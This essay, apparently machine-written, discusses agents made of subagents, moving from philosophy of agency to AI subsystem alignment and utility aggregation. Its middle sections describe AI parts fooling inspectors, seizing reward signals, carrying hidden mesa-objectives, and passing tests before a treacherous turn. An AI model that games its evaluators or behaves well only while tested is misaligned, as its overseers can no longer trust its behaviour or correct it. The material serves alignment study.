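Carol Rovane, a philosopher at Columbia University, thinks List and Pettit don't go far enough. They accept that groups can be agents but still treat human beings as the natural persons, a combination Rovane (2014) calls unstable. In *The Bounds of Agency*, Rovane (1997) argued that something is an agent because it is committed to achieving overall rational unity within one point of view. Such an agent tries to resolve contradictions among its beliefs, rank its aims against each other, and act on the result. She thinks this unity comes from effort and will, and isn't given simply by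 having a body or brain. Several people can therefore be one agent if they commit to reasoning as one. A human being can also contain several agents if parts of that human being pursue unifying projects of their own, according to Metapsychology's review of the book.

On this view, the patient overrules her own thirst if she is committed to weighing it and the operation together, from one point of view. Suppose instead that something in her had its own projects at night and reasoned about them separately from the rest of her life. Her body would then contain two agents, and if the daytime agent emptied the glass before going to bed, it would be interfering with the other. Rovane holds that agents committed to reasoning from a single point of view have the ethical status of persons, so the interference would need the kind of justification required when one person restrains another.

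Rovane's criterion is a commitment, and people often fail to live up to their commitments. A patient who drinks the water and is angry with herself a minute later may still be a single agent. Allowing for such lapses is humane, but it makes the criterion hard to apply from outside, because one night's behavior may not show whether the patient lapsed or a second agent acted.

A serious objection to Rovane's account is that her groups seem to absorb their members. She thinks that when a group achieves rational unity, its members typically can't be rationally unified across their whole lives. On her view, when judge 2 helps write an opinion holding the defendant liable, the thoughts he contributes belong to the court's point of view, and the rest of him is an agent somewhat smaller than a human being. But judge 2 still reads the file, decides how to vote, and can resign. It seems possible to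 put a group's reasoning before one's own opinion without ceasing to be an agent. If that isn't possible, a perfectly unified group is one agent with many bodies and has no subagents to overrule.

Rovane can reply that the conflict is then between the court and the part of the judge that remains private. That fits a judge who keeps his own opinions out of his work on the court. It fits less well when a judge changes his vote because he learns what it will lead to, since he is then also acting as an agent inside the court. Most members of real organisations do this at least some of the time, so Rovane's view is easier to accept for her smaller agents than for her larger ones.

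### Winning a fight and holding an office

Korsgaard pays more attention to how the parts of an agent fit together. She criticizes what she calls the combat model, the familiar picture of reason and passion as two forces in the soul that fight for control. According to this model, a person acts badly because passion has overcome her. But we could equally say that reason has overcome a person who acts well, and then it is unclear why her good actions are any more her own than a blush or a twitch. Adding a person who chooses between the two forces doesn't help, because if she is neither reason nor passion, we don't know who she is or on what principle she could choose.

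The alternative is the constitutional model, which Korsgaard finds in Plato's *Republic*. In this model, appetite makes a proposal, reason decides whether to act on it, and spirit, the part of the soul capable of anger and indignation, carries out the decision. Similarly, a city's people ask for roads, its rulers decide whether to build them, and its officials carry out the decision. Plato defines justice as each part doing its own work without meddling in the work of the others, which can be understood as a rule against one part usurping another's role. A president who starts a war without the congressional consent required by the constitution has usurped Congress's role, even if the war is a good idea. Likewise, a jury's acquittal stands even if later evidence shows that the defendant was guilty.

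Reason's decision therefore counts because of reason's role, however strong or weak reason is. In her later book *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard adds that a person identifies with her constitution, under which reason should rule, rather than directly with her reason. *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, a critical notice of the book, compares this to Canada's foreign minister making a demand of Iran. The demand is Canada's because the country's constitution gives the minister that job, whereas a Canadian pundit who says the same thing speaks only for himself.

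Suppose the patient is thirsty on two nights. On the first, she judges that drinking would be dangerous and leaves the glass alone. On the second, she believes the surgeon, who has told her that she may drink, but she is too frightened to touch the water. The combat model describes both nights in the same way, as a strong fear defeating a weaker thirst. According to the constitutional model, she controls herself only on the first night, because on the second, one of her parts has made a decision it had no authority to make. This seems right, since few people would praise her self-control on the second night, and it is the best reason to prefer the constitutional model.

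The constitution doesn't guarantee that the parts will obey. Bobonich, in *Agency in Plato's Republic*, argues that Plato's appetitive part can work out means to its ends, which makes it much like a subagent. Bobonich also argues that Plato accepts that people sometimes act against what they believe at that moment to be best. An appetite might also prevail without disobeying reason. Plato describes people in whom something other than reason rules, and Johnstone argues that reason is a slave in such a soul because it has to pursue as good whatever goal the ruling part sets. Suppose that the patient's thirst asks for water, her reason concludes that surgeons always exaggerate, and she drinks. Every step happened in the proper order, but her thirst may have been in charge throughout. So to know whether an override was the act of the whole, we need to know where the ruling part got its goal as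 well as whether it was the part entitled to rule.

### How unified is unified enough?

If only a just soul can act as a whole, it seems that nobody can do anything bad, because bad behaviour would be the work of some force inside the person. Korsgaard answers by comparing actions to houses. A house is meant to be a shelter, so one with a leaking roof is a bad house, but it is still a house until it fails too badly to be one. Likewise, a bad action is still an action, but it comes from a person whose constitution unifies them poorly.

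One of Korsgaard's examples is Jeremy, a student who sits down to study for an exam. He feels restless, goes for a walk and sees an interesting book in a shop window. On his way in, he meets a friend and goes to a bar with him instead. The noise there gives him a headache, and he goes home in too much pain to study. He hasn't studied, looked at the book or drunk his beer, and he has hardly had a walk. In her view, each impulse undercut the one before.

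The reviewer agrees that Jeremy had a bad evening but can't see why he is disunified. Jeremy always followed his principle of doing whatever he most wanted at the time, so he has in effect adopted the combat model as his constitution. Korsgaard allows that a person may count a desire's strength as a reason to act on it, and insists that "this is different from its simply winning", so she can't object that he has no constitution and must instead show that his is a worse one. But a much more thoughtful student could have had the same evening if the exam, the book and the friend all mattered to him and unexpectedly conflicted. A tyrant who pursues only power is more single-minded than either student, yet Korsgaard counts him as less unified than Jeremy. The reviewer concludes that she has not explained what sort of unity she means. This seems fair, since a separation of powers deliberately divides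 a government and few people think it makes the government less able to act.

Another of the reviewer's examples, from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, suggests that an agent can act as a whole while acting against the conclusion of its own reasoning. A mother concludes that the balance of reasons favours giving up her child for adoption, but when she has to sign the papers she can't bring herself to do it. She still thinks the reasons favour adoption, but her desire to keep the child prevails, and she endorses that desire, so her refusal appears to be her own act.

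It is also unclear whether an agent may bind itself against its own future decisions. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman with socialist beliefs who expects to inherit land and to become more conservative. He signs a contract to give the land to the peasants, which only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he later asks her to. Korsgaard thinks he is at war with himself and so fails as an agent, because he treats his future reasons only as obstacles. The reviewer replies that even a very good person might have evidence that she will one day lose her moral judgment, and might then have a duty to limit the damage in advance. Emptying the glass at bedtime would be a small example of such foresight, and it would be strange to consider it a failure of the patient's agency.

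Without unanimity, any form of government begins as some people imposing their will on others. Korsgaard illustrates this in the section of her book called *Kant and the Constitutional Model*, where ninety-eight people want to decide things by majority vote and two want a man called Solomon to rule. The ninety-eight can't settle the matter by being the majority, because the group disagrees about whether the majority should rule. As she reads Kant, a state with unjust origins can later become legitimate by becoming a republic with separate powers, in which officials act for the people under the law and no particular person or group is sovereign. The authority of the patient's reason didn't begin with a unanimous agreement among her drives either, so if the analogy works, that authority must also depend on how she now governs herself.

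### One agent that changes its goals

So far the argument has assumed that a mind has parts that are something like agents. According to a rival view, a human being is a single agent who can plan for only one goal at a time, because planning occupies so much of the brain. Thirst and the wish for a safe operation compete for the patient's attention, but neither makes plans. The whole person plans for one goal, while her other goals affect her through simple associations that make the sight of the glass pleasant and the thought of the surgeon unpleasant. Proponents of this view admit that the neuroscientific evidence for it is indirect.

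Self-deception is their hardest case. Someone trying to save money may feel an urge to order a pizza quickly, before he can notice the cost. This looks like a plan by one part of him to get around another, but it could also be a habit, if ordering quickly has spared him an unpleasant thought in the past.

Kulveit answers this kind of objection as he does for companies, by asking whether it makes sense to model the thing as composite. His view doesn't require the brain to contain several planners working at once. He also believes that people differ in their internal architecture, so a model with one agent might suit some minds better than others. This is a reasonable answer, but it obliges him to show that the composite model predicts something, and he says he has no satisfactory account of what separates a real superagent from a mere collection of agents. One possible test is for the man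 in the pizza example to set his phone to show his bank balance before every order. If the orders come from a habit, they should continue as before until the habit fades, but a part with a plan might start paying in cash.

Roelofs, in *You are both one self and many selves*, thinks a person can have several conflicting personas while the mental substrate in which they conflict remains unified. Roelofs recommends that the personas coexist democratically. The distinction between personas and substrate explains how one mind can be divided, but not which persona, if any, has the authority to stop the others.

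### Dictatorship and kindness

Kulveit would rather have desires that trust the whole than an internal dictatorship that suppresses them, and wants a theory that can describe a superagent being kind to its subagents. Korsgaard also rejects dictatorship, even by reason. She calls the unity produced by one part ruling another "just a poor earthly substitute" for the unity of a whole that rules itself. But a constitution mainly settles who decides, and the parts that lose may still fare badly. For example, the patient's reason could refuse every request from every appetite for forty years without exceeding its authority.

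Korsgaard requires reason to rule for the good of the whole. She points out that Kant, who once wrote that every rational being must wish to be free of inclinations, later held that trying to root them out would be harmful and blameworthy. This rules out eliminating a part, but leaves open how much a part may have to give up for the rest.

Kulveit says a formal account of concepts such as kindness would be something like a "Holy grail", and he doesn't claim to have one. Satisfying the parts' present wishes can't be enough, because a cult satisfies the wishes it has given its members. Preserving each part's ability to act isn't obviously right either, since it would protect a craving for alcohol as much as a love of music. Kulveit would also like to describe a fair process by which values change, but a part may approve afterwards of a change it would have resisted beforehand, and he doesn't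 say which opinion should count. A patient who promises herself a large glass of water after an operation, and keeps the promise, treats her thirst better than one who ignores it. But if she does so only to stop the thirst from bothering her, she has no reason to continue once it stops. A definition of kindness would have to settle whether acting from that motive counts.

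## Building parts whose goals do not work against the whole

A patient can't choose whether to feel thirst, but a firm that sets up its own departments, or an AI system that creates helpers for a job, can try to give those parts goals it will never need to overrule. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call this problem subsystem alignment and explain why even a sensible agent may end up with parts whose goals differ from its own. The agent may have to divide its task into subgoals. It may be unable to give a part its real goal and have to use a pointer, an indirect stand-in such as a score. Or it may find its parts by search, trying many candidates and keeping whatever works.

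### The helper that cares only about stairs

In Demski and Garrabrant's example, if an agent that builds houses creates a helper to work on stairs, the helper should care about stairs as parts of houses. A helper that cared only about stairs might use up the timber needed for the roof. But a helper with the builder's entire goal would also have to think about the roof, the plumbing and the budget. The builder would then contain a second house builder, and dividing the work would save nothing.

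Thomas Dietterich's *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* describes a robot that has to get from the left-hand room of a maze to a goal in the right-hand room, losing one point per move. Two doors connect the rooms. The programmer divides the task between a part that leaves the left room and a part that then walks to the goal. The goal is 2 moves from the upper door and 6 from the lower. If the robot is 5 moves from the upper door and 3 from the lower, the first part takes the lower door because it is nearer. The robot then needs 3 + 6 = 9 moves, although the other route takes 5 + 2 = 7. Dietterich calls this result recursively optimal, meaning that each part does its own job as well as possible given the parts below it. It isn't hierarchically optimal, because the whole could do better with the same division of labour.

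The programmer can repair this by giving the first part the value of each door to the whole, −2 for the upper and −6 for the lower. The part then compares −5 − 2 = −7 with −3 − 6 = −9 and takes the upper door, without being given the goal's location. But those two values have to be found first, and one method is to guess them, solve the whole problem, correct the guesses and repeat. This reaches the right values, but Dietterich points out that it isn't always faster than solving the undivided problem.

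The part also becomes less reusable. A part that finds the nearest door works in any building, but one that relies on the values of particular doors needs new values whenever the goal moves. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same trade-off. If each subtask counts rewards until the end of the main task, the combined policy is optimal in theory, but its pieces transfer poorly to other tasks.

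As a compromise, the designer can give a part only the facts about the larger task that are relevant to its own. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) points out this option in Dietterich's method. The stair helper might learn the ceiling height and how much timber it may use. This works if the designer knows in advance which facts matter.

If a subgoal is badly chosen, every part can achieve its own goal while the whole task is never finished. Suppose the robot can also walk back to the left, and the programmer counts the second part as finished when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the right-hand room. From most squares a door is nearer than the goal, so the robot walks out. The first part then takes it out of the left-hand room again, and the robot goes back and forth forever. Dietterich fixes this by counting only arrival at the goal as success,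 but warns that such mistakes are hard to avoid in more complicated tasks.

A subagent may not need the full goal of the larger agent if it leaves available the resources that other parts are likely to need. A cook who goes out for cocoa doesn't smash the eggs on her way, because the cake needs eggs too. In a restaurant, she can't know what the other cooks will need tomorrow, but she can leave clean plates, counter space and money available, since these help with almost any dish. Some alignment researchers hope to build AI systems whose goals all include this kind of consideration for other goals, but they haven't yet worked out exactly what constraints it involves.

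### Doing the job and seeming to do it

A whole has to judge a part's work by something it can observe. Demski and Garrabrant ask how the whole can get a part to do a job, rather than just convince the whole that it is doing the job, without giving the part its entire goal. Jensen found that firms have this problem whenever they tie pay to targets.

Suppose the house builder employs an inspector who scores stairs from 0 to 10. He gives sound stairs 8. He would give rotten stairs 0 if he knew about the rot, but 10 if a thick coat of varnish fooled him. A helper that wants the highest score will therefore varnish rotten stairs instead of building sound ones.

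In 2011, Daniel Dewey proposed a different kind of agent, the observation-utility maximiser. Before acting, it predicts the outcome of each plan and scores that outcome by the standard, instead of predicting what score it will receive. Such a helper builds sound stairs because varnish over rot is worth 0 by the inspector's standard. Demski and Garrabrant note that a capable agent will keep working against most attempts to stop it from seizing its reward signal, but that an observation-utility maximiser has no incentive to seize it.

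The standard can still be wrong. If it counts only the number of steps, the helper will honestly build many useless ones. The helper could instead learn what people want, but then it may try to change what they want because that is easier than satisfying them. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a drug that makes people want nothing except the drug. A part that learned all the values of the whole would also become the second house builder again.

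Everitt and colleagues suggested in 2017 that an agent should get its information about each situation from other situations, so that a corrupted source isn't the only evidence for its own accuracy. The builder could ask the inspector, the plumbers and the previous residents about the stairs. This helps as long as the helper can't influence all of them.

### When one part outgrows another

Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent with two subsystems. The epistemic subsystem has the goal of forming accurate beliefs. The instrumental subsystem acts on the world and uses those beliefs to tell how well it is doing. If the instrumental subsystem becomes much more capable than the epistemic one, it may find that the easiest way to do well by that measure is to fool the epistemic subsystem.

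The stair helper shows how suddenly this can happen. Let s be the chance that varnish fools the inspector, and suppose that the helper scores 0 if it doesn't. Varnishing then has an expected score of 10s, compared with 8 for honest work, so a helper that wants a high score will cheat when s is above 0.8. At s = 0.6, it expects only 6 from cheating, so it builds sound stairs. If it gets better at varnishing and s rises to 0.9, it cheats, though its goal hasn't changed.

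A design is robust to relative scale if it doesn't depend on its parts being similarly powerful. Generative adversarial networks lack this property. One neural network learns to produce convincing fakes while another learns to detect them, and training can fail if either gets so far ahead that the other can no longer learn from it. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that an agent shouldn't rely on outsmarting its intelligent parts unless there is a strong reason to think it always can.

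One commenter on Garrabrant's post *Robustness to Scale* was ambivalent about this requirement because strong empirical evidence is often available. Such evidence is useful but can go out of date. Anyone who tested the stair helper at s = 0.6 would have found it honest, but would have had to test it again after every improvement.

A stronger epistemic subsystem isn't necessarily safer. In the comments on *Subsystem Alignment* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018), an earlier version of the argument, Garrabrant imagined one that slightly falsifies its picture of the world to trick the rest of the agent into giving it more control. It then uses that control to destroy anything surprising, which makes the world easier to predict. He called this pretty unrealistic and expected real systems to go wrong in less recognisable ways. He and Demski also admit that treating the two subsystems as separate agents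 isn't very realistic.

### Small jobs with deadlines

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in the same comments that the argument seems to assume parts have long-term goals. A part might instead have limited time, a limited set of actions, or only normal strategies to choose from. When Shah writes a post, he aims to make it good and seldom thinks about his wider goals, but he doesn't recheck every word or compress every sentence as much as possible. He suspected that an unfamiliar strategy would make him consider those wider goals again.

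Nobody answered Shah directly, but David Manheim replied to a related point from another commenter, nostalgebraist, who had worked on a machine learning model that could only choose which items to show a user. Nostalgebraist argued that not much could go wrong even if a superhuman AI replaced the model, because it would have no other way to affect anything. Manheim replied that the difficulty doesn't depend on how clever the part is. He argued that if the whole can't pass on its full objective, the part's goal isn't fully defined, and restricting the part won't complete that goal.

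Both sides are partly right. Limits make it harder for a part to do damage, and Manheim's reply doesn't show otherwise, but they don't make the part's goal a good one. The government office buys mediocre software in September because it has a deadline. A part that cares only about this year won't plot for decades, but it will also ignore the harm its choices do to the larger agent next year, much as the robot ignored what was beyond the nearest door.

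Demski and Garrabrant think that aligning parts may not be very difficult when people design them entirely, or when an AI creates them for explicit subgoals. Shah's limits are most practical in those cases and harder to rely on when nobody designed the part.

### Parts that nobody designed

Writing a program that searches for a good translation system is easier than writing the translation system itself. Most modern AI comes from such searches, in which a training process adjusts a neural network until it performs well. If the problem is complex enough, the network that performs best may itself search for ways to reach a goal.

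*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below", for a trained network that selects its outputs by an objective of its own. Nobody wrote down this objective, called the mesa-objective. The training process is the base optimizer, and it selects networks by the base objective. Training rewards results, so any mesa-objective that gives good results in training may survive.

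Hubinger and colleagues describe a programmer who rewards an agent for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. Pursuing "reach a door" or "reach something red" earns the same reward. The programmer then puts the agent into a maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors. The agent may go to the doors, or it may navigate competently to the red objects. They call the problem of matching the mesa-objective to the base objective inner alignment. Outer alignment is the separate problem of choosing a base objective that matches what the programmers want.

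A network is a mesa-optimizer if it searches internally for ways to reach a goal, and we can't always tell from its behaviour whether it does. Hubinger and colleagues also warn that the term means the network itself, not a subagent hidden inside it. The network becomes a subagent when a larger agent uses it as a part.

A builder could search for things that aren't agents, such as stair designs, instead of helpers that care about stairs. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that a powerful search will avoid producing agents, since being an agent is useful for so many purposes. The builder could also test the part thoroughly, but a part that understands its situation may behave well to survive the tests and stop once it sees that they are over. Nick Bostrom coined the term "treacherous turn" for this. The builder can fake the end of testing many times, but training mostly improves average performance,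 and a single betrayal at the worst possible moment hardly affects the average.

Demski and Garrabrant show how little testing can prove in the worst case. Suppose we need a program that only ever prints 1, and we can't understand its code. Some programs of length L print 1 for a long time and then print 0. Let BB(L) be the largest number of 1s that any of them prints before its first 0. To be certain of a program of length L, we would have to watch it print more than BB(L) ones, and BB(L) grows faster than any computable function. Averaging over all programs of length L doesn't help, even if we assume that only one of them takes that long to print a 0. The number of programs is exponential in L, and BB(L) divided by an exponential still grows faster than any computable function.

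This result concerns certainty over an unlimited future. A firm that needs a part for ten years can accept a weaker guarantee, and it may be able to inspect how the part works. But a program can wait until just after any fixed test to misbehave, so a long clean record is weak evidence about a part that has a reason to wait.

### What trained agents turn out to want

Experiments have since shown that trained agents can skilfully pursue the wrong goal, but they have not shown that the agents do so through an inner search. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes the best-known case, which involved a video game called CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers placed it at random, the agents still got past the obstacles but ignored the coin and headed for the end.

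*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compared training methods and varied how often agents met levels that distinguish the true goal from a substitute. In two tasks about finding cheese, every method produced agents that did well on ordinary levels, where the two goals call for the same behaviour. On distinguishing levels, agents succeeded at the substitute goal to the extent that they failed at the true one, so they had evidently kept their skills, although the researchers never trained them on the substitute. In a third task, about keys and chests, agents trained on distinguishing levels alone were the only ones that did badly on ordinary levels.

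Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when an agent learns one goal after another. They trained 12 agents in small mazes, each to find one object, such as a red cross. They then trained copies of these agents on a second object, which produced 96 more agents. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. Finally, they put all 108 agents into mazes with two objects, using 276 pairs of objects and running each pair 100 times. Some of the objects had colours or shapes that no agent had met in training.

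These agents had never had to choose between objects, so their choices could have been erratic. Brown and Young tested whether each agent acted as though every object had a score, with

P(A rather than B) = 1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

If A scores one point more than B, and B one point more than C, the agent should choose A over B 73 percent of the time and A over C 88 percent of the time. The agents' preferences, which nobody had asked for, were fairly coherent, since scores fitted to three quarters of the data correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73 percent of the remaining pairs.

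Those preferences also outlasted retraining. Agents still valued the features of their first object after they had learned to find a second, even when the second had none of those features. If the two objects shared a feature, agents valued that feature more, and the second object's new feature much less, than they otherwise would have. Reversing the order of training could therefore change an agent's final preferences. This means that retraining a part for another job may not remove its old goal.

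These are small networks in toy mazes, and in many of the tests neither object had ever been a goal, so the agent had no right choice to make. But Brown and Young also found a partial remedy, a model that tracks how a few values would change during training. It predicted the agents' choices well, even after types of training it hadn't been fitted to. If something similar worked for larger systems, a whole could judge a part by its training history as well as by its behaviour in tests.

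### Managing a part or trusting it

In 2026 alignment researchers began to distinguish between managed and unmanaged subagents. Suppose an agent wants caffeine and creates a subagent to get coffee. The coffee machine is broken, so the agent decides to have tea. An unmanaged subagent would keep trying to get coffee, perhaps by interfering with the tea. A managed subagent works within limits its manager sets. The manager may require reports, keep it from considering certain options, punish it or shut it down. Most real subagents fall between the two.

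A manager may have to block many useful thoughts to keep a part away from a few dangerous ones. For example, a stair helper that isn't allowed to consider whether the house needs stairs will never suggest a bungalow. Advocates of the distinction report that closely managed agents seem weaker in surprisingly many ways, because they can't follow an inquiry wherever it leads or rely on their own reasoning. They offer this as an observation, without measurements. One critic replied that restrictions can also make an agent more capable, as when someone made to eat well has more energy. The advocates accept this for restrictions that the agent agrees with, but think that constant friction does more harm than good.

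The alternative is to choose parts that are honest, open about what they are doing and willing to accept correction, and then leave them free. Such a part can question anything, and it avoids obstructing the whole because it prefers to. But the whole has to know which parts have these qualities.

Suppose 80 percent of candidates are trustworthy and always pass a test, while each of the others has a 50 percent chance of failing it. A candidate who passes once is trustworthy with probability 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5), or about 89 percent. After three independent passes, the probability is 97 percent. But if untrustworthy candidates can recognise the test, they will all pass, and the probability will stay at 80 percent however often the whole repeats the test.

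Choosing parts for trustworthiness is also a search, and it selects whatever looks trustworthy to the searcher, so it can go wrong in the way Demski and Garrabrant describe. The whole can reduce this danger by managing a new part closely at first and giving it more freedom as evidence of its trustworthiness builds up, as many employers do with new staff. The most useful evidence comes from occasions when the part could have gained by cheating and had no reason to suspect a test.

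## Combining the parts' goals into one utility function

Trustworthy parts can still want different things, and a whole that has to decide between them needs a goal of its own. One way to get it is to add up the parts' goals. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, the economist John Harsanyi (1955) showed that, under three assumptions, the whole's goal must be such a sum. He was writing about a society and its citizens. Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem*, suggests that the result may also apply to a family, the European Union, or a person acting for their future selves.

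### Harsanyi's theorem

The three assumptions are that every member maximises expected utility, that the whole does too, and that whenever all the members are indifferent between two gambles, so is the whole. The whole's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant:

U = c₀ + c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + … + cₘuₘ.

An agent acts as if it maximises expected utility when its preferences obey the four axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Such an agent can compare any two gambles (completeness). If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C (transitivity). If it ranks B between A and C, it likes some gamble with A and C as the possible outcomes exactly as much as B (continuity). If it prefers A to B, it still does when the same chance of C is mixed into both (independence).

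Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof that needs hardly any mathematics. Ann and Bob are dividing fruit. For both of them a coconut is the worst fruit, with a utility of 0, and a banana is the best, with a utility of 1. An apple is worth a to Ann, and a strawberry is worth s to Bob. Now compare two bets on a fair coin:

- on heads Ann gets an apple and Bob a strawberry, and on tails both get coconuts;
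- on heads Ann gets an apple and Bob a coconut, and on tails Ann gets a coconut and Bob a strawberry.

Ann has a 50 percent chance of her apple in both bets, and Bob has a 50 percent chance of his strawberry. Neither minds which bet they get, so the whole can't mind either. If two coconuts have a utility of 0 for the whole, it follows that

U(apple, strawberry) = U(apple, coconut) + U(coconut, strawberry).

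Ann values an apple as much as a gamble that gives her a banana with probability a and a coconut otherwise. When Bob gets a coconut either way, the whole must share Ann's preferences. So if we set U(coconut, coconut) to 0, U(apple, coconut) is wa, where w is U(banana, coconut). If v and s are the matching numbers for Bob, with s describing how he values a strawberry, the whole's utility for Ann getting an apple and Bob getting a strawberry is wa + vs.

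The theorem also rules out a whole that dislikes inequality. Such a whole would prefer the bet in which Ann and Bob are lucky or unlucky together, but neither of them cares about that, so the whole can't either. Harsanyi wanted this result because he thought a society has no interests separate from those of its members. Hänni is less sure that this holds for every whole, and thinks a human mind probably has some preferences that it doesn't hold on behalf of any of its parts, in which case the theorem doesn't describe that mind.

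Hänni's own proof is more general. It treats each utility function as an arrow, with one coordinate per outcome. If the whole's arrow were not a combination of the members' arrows and a constant, some piece of it would be at right angles to all of them. Shifting the probabilities slightly in the direction of that piece would change the whole's expected utility and nobody else's, which contradicts the third assumption. Oddly, nothing so far prevents the weights from being negative. A whole that wanted the exact opposite of what its members want would also be indifferent whenever they all were. To exclude it, we have to assume as well that if every member finds one gamble at least as good as another, the whole does too. (According to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), Harsanyi's original proof contains a mistake, but later proofs of the theorem don't depend on it.)

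### Ten cakes

Richard Ngo thinks a weighted sum is a poor basis for agents to join forces. In his example, Alice and Bob each care only about how much cake they get, and their utilities are linear, so the tenth cake is worth as much as the first. Suppose there are ten cakes, of which Alice gets c, and the weights are w for Alice and v for Bob. The whole's utility is

wc + v(10 − c) = 10v + (w − v)c.

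If w is larger than v, the combined utility is highest when Alice gets all ten cakes, and if v is larger, it is highest when Bob gets them all. If the weights are equal, the whole is indifferent to who gets the cakes, so even the smallest bribe would make it hand Bob's share to Alice.

The example depends on the utilities being linear. If c cakes were worth √c to whoever ate them, equal weights would give Alice and Bob five each, and doubling Alice's weight would give her eight and him two. One critic also argued that people with linear utilities shouldn't mind an all-or-nothing deal. Suppose their money buys 12 cakes for whoever turns out to be cheaper to supply, or 10 for the other, and each is equally likely to be cheaper. Splitting the money evenly gets each 5.5 cakes on average. A whole that weighted them equally would spend it all on whoever was cheaper, so each could expect ½ × 12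 = 6.

Ngo accepted this but thought the deal would fail unless conditions were ideal. Both would have reason to lie about costs, and whoever was going to get no cake would have reason to back out.

### Why not toss a coin?

Alice and Bob could toss a coin for the ten cakes. That seems fairer than giving them all to Alice, but a whole that maximises expected utility can't prefer it. With both weights equal to 1, the toss has an expected utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 10 = 10, the same as giving all ten cakes to either of them. As in Kosoy's model, a toss can't be better than its best result. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, a comment on Harsanyi's paper, raised this as an objection to the theorem. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, notes that Amartya Sen later elaborated the criticism and that Harsanyi responded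 in 1975.

If the whole is indifferent between Alice getting the cakes and Bob getting them, the independence axiom implies that it can't prefer a coin toss between the two, because swapping one outcome for the other in half of all cases can't make a gamble better. Anyone who thinks the toss is better has to reject the axiom for the whole, even if each member obeys it.

Garrabrant does reject it. Under what he calls geometric rationality, a whole takes each member's expected utility, raises it to the power of that member's weight, and multiplies the results. When the weights are equal, we can just compare the products of the expected utilities. Giving Alice all the cakes scores 10 × 0 = 0, and the toss scores 5 × 5 = 25, so this whole strictly prefers the toss. Its choices depend on which outcome counts as zero for each member, but not on the units of utility, since doubling all of Bob's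 numbers doubles every product.

His main example is a married couple choosing where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob may also get a job offer in California. He would like California far more than either city, and Alice would like it about as much as Boston. These invented numbers fit his description.

| | Alice | Bob | Sum | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Atlanta** | 3 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
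| **Boston** | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| **California** | 2 | 10 | 12 | 20 |

If California were out of the question, a couple who compared products would choose Boston. Suppose instead that the offer has an 80 percent chance of coming, and that they will take it if it comes but need a second choice in case it doesn't. With Atlanta as the second choice, Alice expects 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.2 and Bob expects 8.4, for a product of 18.48. With Boston, they expect 2 and 8.8, for a product of 17.6. They choose Atlanta because Bob expects so much from California that giving up Boston reduces his expected utility only slightly. This violates independence, since an 80 percent chance of California has reversed their choice between the other two cities.

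*On The Independence Axiom* gives the standard defence of the axioms, which is that anyone who violates them can be turned into a money pump. Suppose the offer doesn't come and someone charges the couple a penny to switch from Atlanta to Boston. If they compare the two cities afresh, they will pay, even though they could have had Boston as their second choice for free. Garrabrant replies that they won't pay, because they will keep to the plan they made when California was still possible. This works only if Bob keeps his word when he has the most to gain by breaking it.

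Other defenders say that the couple never violated the axiom. Moving to Atlanta after missing out on California is a different outcome from moving to Atlanta without that history, and the couple may value it differently. But if outcomes can include anything about how someone reached them, almost no preferences violate independence. Another suggestion is that Bob should pay Alice to live in Boston. Garrabrant assumes that no payment could make up for so large a decision, which is plausible for some couples but less so for two departments of a firm.

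A better defence is that the couple can keep their plan and still satisfy the axiom. If Alice's utility has a weight of 3 and Bob's a weight of 1, Atlanta as the second choice scores 3 × 2.2 + 8.4 = 15, against 14.8 for Boston. If the offer fails and the weights stay the same, Atlanta still wins by 11 to 10, so nobody can get them to pay to switch to Boston. A whole can therefore be fair in setting its weights and maximise ordinary expected utility afterwards. But it can't let the weights depend on its prospects, as this couple does. Without the chance of California, Bob would never have agreed to count for a third as much as Alice. It seems sensible for a bargain to depend on that chance, so independence is more convincing as a rule for a whole that already has its weights than for members who are still deciding them.

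### Members who disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that the members and the whole agree on the probabilities. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) asks what happens when two people with different beliefs build a machine to act for both of them.

In his example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will find a single cake and decide who gets it. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them, and half a cake is worth 20. Alice is 90 percent sure the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 percent sure it will look green. If the robot gives Alice the cake when it sees red and Bob the cake when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet to the 20 they would get from splitting the cake.

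A robot with fixed weights can't carry out the bet. If Alice's weight is r and Bob's is 1 − r, the robot, after seeing the cake, compares 30r for giving Alice everything, 20 for splitting, and 30(1 − r) for giving Bob everything. None of these values depends on the cake's colour. Critch also proves that even if the colour breaks ties, at least one of the two would still expect less than 27.

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy would be better for one member without being worse for another. Critch proves that a Pareto optimal machine must judge how well an action serves each member by that member's own beliefs. It must also multiply each member's weight by the probability that the member had given to what the machine has since observed.

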